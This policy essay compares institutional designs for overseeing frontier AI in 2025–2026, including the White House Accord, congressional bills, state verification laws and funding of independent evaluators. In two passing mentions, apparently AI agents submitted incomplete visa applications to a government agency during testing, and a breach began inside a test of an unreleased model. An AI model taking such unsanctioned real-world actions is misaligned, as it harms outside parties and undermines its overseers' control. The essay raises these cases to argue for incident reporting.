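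The AI Act gave companies a reason to agree on a code of practice. Their legal duties would start on 2 August 2025 with or without one, and if the code failed, the Commission could write common rules itself. The fallback for British carbon budgets also encouraged agreement. The AI Office could finish the code itself, which it could not do with the standards whose delay led to the Digital Omnibus.

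The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they think a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate or apply the stricter rules to that model, but does not have to. The Commission chooses the panel's members for renewable two-year terms, so they could face the same suspicion as a commissioner seeking reappointment. The Commission was still recruiting members in the second half of 2025, so the panel has almost no record from the downturn.

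The UN panel is unusual because governments created it while interest was low. The General Assembly agreed on its design in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with support from the UN secretariat, and must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They cannot test models or make developers answer questions, so they depend on what companies and national institutes publish, and they have less evidence when the American institute stops publishing.

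Governments at Bletchley commissioned a separate group of scientists, which has kept reporting despite having no formal powers. It published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with Britain's institute as its secretariat. The group summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, which probably makes governments with different views more willing to tolerate it.

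### Why the institutes fared differently

The British and American AI safety institutes began in the same week with similar jobs, but only the British one still publishes. Neither had a basis in statute, so legal protection cannot explain the difference.

Money, and the larger staff it buys, might explain the difference, and so might politics. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, but the new ministers also supported the institute, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. Britain is also home to fewer of the largest developers than the United States, and its intelligence agencies may have felt less need to take over the testing. With only two countries to compare and at least four possible explanations, nobody can tell which mattered most.

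The period of low interest was also short, lasting about fifteen months, from January 2025 to the spring of 2026. American accident investigators waited decades for train control. A body can last fifteen months on money and plans left over from better times. It would be a much harder test if the public also stopped worrying and the British institute's four-year budget ended.

### Promises by the developers

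Companies also made promises at each high point, and these did not depend on continued government interest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum kept working through the downturn, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Like the electricity industry's rule-writer, it survived because its work was useful to the companies that paid for it. But it cannot make a member adopt a safeguard, and it has little reason to propose one that all its members would dislike.

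A company can withdraw a promise about its own conduct. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on.

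That argument could have been made equally well in 2023, though it may be right. Anthropic gave up little by making the pledge while the dangerous models were hypothetical, but keeping it meant giving up much more as those models got closer. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, with a company in place of the government. Anthropic had written the rule, approved it and was responsible for enforcing it, so it could change the rule without any outsider's consent.

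Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage when no law requires it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards. The pause came during a national debate about AI safety, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when the issue gets less public attention.

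In the same statement, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing certain levels of capability, defined partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first level, the main condition would be that people could still monitor the model. This may be a good idea, but it also bears out the earlier worry about developers drafting rules first, and here a developer is choosing the measurement too.

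### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the results.

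The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, making the steps law "may make sense" over time.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that it has no statutory authority. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It had 120 days to recommend what the government should do, making its report due about 1 February 2027.

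The Force is therefore a proposing body of a kind, but it has no insulation, and the president can dismiss its officials. Clayton has said that it is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Compulsory reporting would go further than anything in the Accord, which suggests that a body without insulation can sometimes propose stricter rules, at least while the public is alarmed.

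Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
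| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors would thus start work a month before the companies had to settle the standards to be checked. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, who report to the companies' boards. Outsiders will learn little from the audits unless the companies choose to publish them or a law requires it.

In 2023, Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies similar to those in the Accord. Trump took no interest in them when he returned to office, yet Anthropic and OpenAI continued to let the American institute test their models, presumably because the arrangement suited them. Some audits could likewise continue if the next president ignored the Accord. A company that had told investors and customers about its auditor would find it awkward to dismiss that auditor, and would risk legal trouble if it claimed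 to have audits that never happened.

State laws may do more to keep the audits going. Illinois already requires safety audits, and in October California enacted a system for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that must hire an auditor for one state has less to gain from dropping the Accord. Antitrust law gives companies a reason to leave it, because the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

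The Force has even less to keep it going. Its leaders all have other jobs, and once it has delivered its report, nothing obliges this president or the next to ask for another. To outlast Trump, it would need an act of Congress that gave it permanent staff and a date for its next report. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

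## Designs proposed for AI in 2026, compared

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory basis, but by December 2026 members of Congress had drafted several bills that would create a permanent federal regulator for frontier models. Developers, states and academics had proposed other designs. Public debate has mostly been about who could stop a dangerous model. If interest fades again, it will matter at least as much who writes the next rule and which rules apply if nobody writes one.

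### Bills in Congress

Three of the bills would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the version she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organisations to check how developers manage risk. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would mostly check developers against plans the developers wrote themselves.

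How much a developer must do under FRONTIER depends on its size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that has also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would face an assessment every six months. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated. An earlier draft let the Commerce Secretary update key definitions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), but that would help only if the secretary remained interested in doing so.

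Trahan revised the bill in November. Lau and colleagues report that the new version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. They also report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model, but independent verifiers would do the testing.

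Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The American AI institute could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states may exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

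The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a system as capable as one that costs $400 million to train today would cost $100 million in two years, and the bill would not cover it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

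A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safeguards (Kyler, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework in which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and the framework does not define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

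Nobody knows which of these proposals could pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for legislation in both parties' interest in AI safety, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Designs from developers, academics and other countries

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and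 colleagues, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of an independent regulator that would vet models "with industry input".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has favoured an aviation-style agency with mandatory third-party testing. But in October Politico published a much more cautious draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack, that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

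Existing law already gives the US government some power to stop AI models. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A law that listed the only grounds for stopping a model could rule out such ad hoc action. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders but also remove an option that a worried government might need.

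Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a stronger outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline included government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. The company's two drafts differ so much that a public body would be unwise to rely on developers for its first text.

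OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to every design that makes a model's release depend on a test.

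Stavros Gadinis proposes a body modelled on the board that writes international accounting standards. In *Guardrails for Growth* (November 2026), a House of Commons committee recommended a regulator separate from Britain's AI Security Institute. The split might help the institute keep developers' cooperation, since a company may share less with a body that can fine it. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. An organisation of states like this would reach American developers only if the United States joined, or if its members required companies selling in their markets to follow its rules.

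### Who writes the rules, and what happens if nobody does

The first table compares the power to make rules. Under the federal bills, Congress can always change the result by passing another law.

| Design | Who may propose a rule | Who may change or refuse it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Commerce Department, mainly on tests and verifiers | Congress | Developers follow their own safety plans |
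| SAFE AI | Commerce Department and the AI institute | Congress | Old standards stay, and models come out unless the secretary blocks them |
| MONITOR | Commerce Department | Congress | No new advanced model comes out |
| Sanders and Casar | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Congress | The pause continues |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress and a charter authority | Congress | Large companies have no right to operate |
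| Amodei's November outline | Congress, and an agency under it | Congress | Developers wait for a fixed period, then go ahead |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | Its federal supervisor, if it follows FINRA | Testing stays voluntary |
| Accounting-style board | The board | Governments, by refusing all or part | Existing rules stay |
| California's verification law | A state agency, for verifiers only | The state legislature | Developers need no verification |

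None of these designs appears to give one body the exclusive right to propose rules. In the United States, such a right could cover only agency rules. An accounting-style board comes fairly close because governments do not normally write rival standards, although any government could.

The July version of FRONTIER did contain an exclusive power of another kind. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an emergency order from the secretary would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections are reasonable, but if the secretary declined to act, nobody else in the federal government could act on those grounds. The secretary, whom the president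 can dismiss, would therefore be a gatekeeper over enforcement.

The designs differ most in what happens when the regulator stops doing its job. Under FRONTIER or California's law, little changes for developers if the regulator loses interest. Under MONITOR, new releases stop if the regulator stops working, so developers would have a strong reason to keep it staffed and busy. The Sanders and Casar pause would give them an even stronger reason, because they could not resume work until the new department had finished its safeguards.

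The setter model shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose Congress had to approve the department's safeguards but could not propose its own, and its ideal strictness was 30. If the fallback were a complete halt (100), Congress would accept safeguards as strict as 90, because they are 60 points from its ideal and a halt is 70 points away. In reality, Congress could end the pause by passing its own law, so the department would get much less. A department whose leaders wanted weak safeguards could also adopt them and lift the pause without asking anyone.

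A strict fallback therefore protects against neglect but does little against a government that wants looser rules. Under a president who disliked MONITOR, the regulator's head could approve every application. The American institute's experience in 2026 suggests that such opposition may be as likely as neglect.

### Who controls the members and the money

The second table covers insulation and enforcement. The entries on federal appointments assume the usual rules for an executive agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let presidents dismiss most regulators at will.

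| Design | Who appoints and dismisses the leaders | Who pays | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR | The president | Congress pays the regulator | Commerce Department |
| Sanders and Casar | The president | Congress | The new department |
| Jayapal's charters | The president | Companies, through charter fees | The charter authority |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | The president | Congress, unless the agency charges fees | The agency |
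| Hassabis's standards body | Its board and member companies, if it follows FINRA | Developers | Nobody at first, then the body and its supervisor |
| Accounting-style board | A foundation's trustees | A mixture of sources | Governments that adopt the standards |
| California's verification law | The governor, who appoints the agency's head | The state, and companies that hire verifiers | Nobody, because verification is optional |

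The federal designs with real enforcement powers all leave their leaders exposed to the president, while the better-insulated boards depend on others to enforce their rules. It seems a missed opportunity that debate over these bills has focused so heavily on the power to block instead of on pairing an enforcer with a protected adviser. The British committee's plan comes closest to that pairing.

SAFE AI would be especially vulnerable to yearly budget decisions because its evaluators are public employees. For example, placing ten evaluators at each of six developers, at $250,000 per evaluator, would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times the American institute's whole budget in 2026. Congress could empty those posts by cutting their funding, without repealing any law. FRONTIER and MONITOR would cost taxpayers less because private verifiers would do the testing, but someone would have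 to decide who hires the verifiers.

### The argument over funding and access

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare developers who pay for their own evaluation with banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. The agencies kept the banks' business by giving generous ratings.

One proposal would split the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for testing tools shared by all evaluators. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil liberties group. This division is sensible because the specifications are where a developer could gain most from a small change in wording. It also suits a body that proposes rules, because drafting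 specifications costs far less than testing models, and a foundation or a modest public grant could pay for it.

Their second proposal is to put funding and access into the same multi-year agreement. At present, a developer grants access one model at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. Under a combined agreement, a developer couldn't quietly withdraw funding or access while continuing the other to appear cooperative. But a developer that no longer wanted its evaluators could wait for the agreement to expire.

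In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues worry that the market for verifiers is forming faster than the rules for it. Developers have limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies, but disputes soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. Many evaluators also share friends and assumptions with the staff they are supposed to check.

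Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Their design includes a common fund with its own administrator, and a reserve to pay for second opinions when a company disputes a finding. A developer could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to hire another. Somebody would still have to set the size of the fund and appoint the administrator, who would become an obvious target for capture.

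Their procedure for access is more detailed. Before testing, the verifier writes down the question it wants to answer and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must offer an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a final and binding decision. In the United States that arbitrator might have to be a public body, given how the courts have treated private organisations with power over companies. Time would also be a problem, because a ten-day dispute would use up a third of the review under the Hassabis plan.

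The paper's most useful idea is that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding. If a developer withholds its records, the verifier reports which questions it could not answer, and the developer does not pass. This gives the verifier leverage without the power to seize records, but only if the result has consequences for the developer. A developer refused a licence under MONITOR would hand over the records quickly, while one that had volunteered for verification in California could simply withdraw. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

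The two papers differ on what verifiers should look for. Nguyen and colleagues mainly discuss frontier models and the secrets that testing them will reveal, although they also want money set aside for checks on privacy and rights. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda, and that verifiers should also examine ordinary uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For a body concerned with frontier models, this broader work could take up the time of scarce experts. It could also keep verifiers in business when nobody is worried about catastrophe, much as routine work kept the electricity and accounting bodies going.

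### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists the main laws on frontier models. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

California's newer law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, it does not require any developer to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by competent and financially independent auditors but doesn't name an authority to approve the auditors. Developers might therefore use California's list to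 satisfy Illinois law, although neither state planned this.

Other states are trying weaker incentives. Connecticut will choose up to five verifiers for a pilot, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if sued. That could persuade companies to take part without a mandate, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient verifier. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, which is one of the few provisions anywhere aimed directly at drift.

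California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature may reject these proposals. The expert group is not a permanent body, and future governors do not have to convene another.

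Congress can override state AI laws. The June draft that came before FRONTIER would have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing AI models. FRONTIER's July version would have barred states from imposing new duties in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. That change may do more to help AI rules last than any of the bills' powers to block a model, because it leaves dozens of state legislatures free to propose rules when the federal government does not. But developers may face conflicting rules, and a small state with little expertise could write a bad one.

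### A new government in 2029

The table compares two designs under a president who wants looser rules and takes office on 20 January 2029. It assumes that the president's party controls both houses of Congress but has fewer than 60 senators. The first design is the SAFE AI Act, assumed to pass in March 2027 as drafted. The second is an industry-funded standards body like the one Hassabis proposed. For this design, the table assumes that by 2029 Congress has made the body's tests compulsory and given a federal supervisor the same powers over it that the SEC has over FINRA.

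| What the government wants | SAFE AI Act | Industry-funded standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the people in charge | First day, by the president (a Senate majority later confirms successors) | Supervisors on the first day, but not the body's own board |
| Stop enforcing the rules | First day, by the new secretary | Only with the board's cooperation |
| Loosen the standards | Spring 2029 by a majority of both houses if the standards are recent, otherwise a year or more by agency decision | About 45 days if the body proposes it, or a year or more if the supervisor has to overrule the body |
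| Repeal the law | A House majority and, under present rules, 60 senators | The same |

Under SAFE AI, the new president would first replace the Commerce Secretary, who would leave with the old government. An acting secretary could decline to block any model from the first day, and could also cancel existing emergency orders, move the evaluators to other work and stop publishing their results. None of these steps would need a vote. Courts could intervene if the government openly ignored a duty in the Act, but they generally let agencies decide when to enforce.

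The standards themselves would be harder to remove. An agency that wants to cancel a rule normally has to publish its plan, consider comments and explain its decision. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that it had not adequately explained the decision. With lawsuits, cancelling the standards could easily take until 2031.

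But the Act's delay would give the new government a quicker way to cancel the AI standards. Most of the Act's measures would start in September 2028, 18 months after it passed. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can cancel rules that agencies issued in roughly the last few months of the old one. This takes only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, not the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. Congress cancelled more than a dozen rules this way in 2017. The agency cannot then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. So if the government issued its first AI standards in September 2028, the new Congress could cancel them by the following May. The sponsors could avoid most of this danger by requiring final standards within a year.

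Some of SAFE AI would survive. The bill makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If victims can bring claims themselves, the new secretary could not stop them, and developers would still have to consider the cost of an accident.

The president would have less control over the industry-funded body on the first day. He could dismiss the federal supervisors but not the body's board or its testers, whom the developers pay. If the developers also preferred looser rules, the body would propose them, and the supervisor could approve them about 45 days after publishing them for comment. FINRA's procedure allows more time, but a friendly supervisor would have no reason to use it. The government could therefore get weaker standards by April without a vote in Congress, and the body's independence from the president would not have delayed them.

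If the developers wanted to keep the tests, the same body would be a considerable obstacle to loosening the rules. Large developers might want to keep them because investors and foreign customers valued the results, or because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The supervisor would have to rewrite the standards itself, with the same notice, comments and lawsuits as under SAFE AI, and testing would continue in the meantime. But the new president could offer developers something else they wanted, such as faster permits for data centres, in return for a proposal to loosen the rules.

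In both cases, the rules in California, New York and Illinois would still apply unless Congress had overridden them, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress had overridden them as part of a deal to set up the industry-funded body, as developers would probably ask, the new government would have none of these state rules left to undo.
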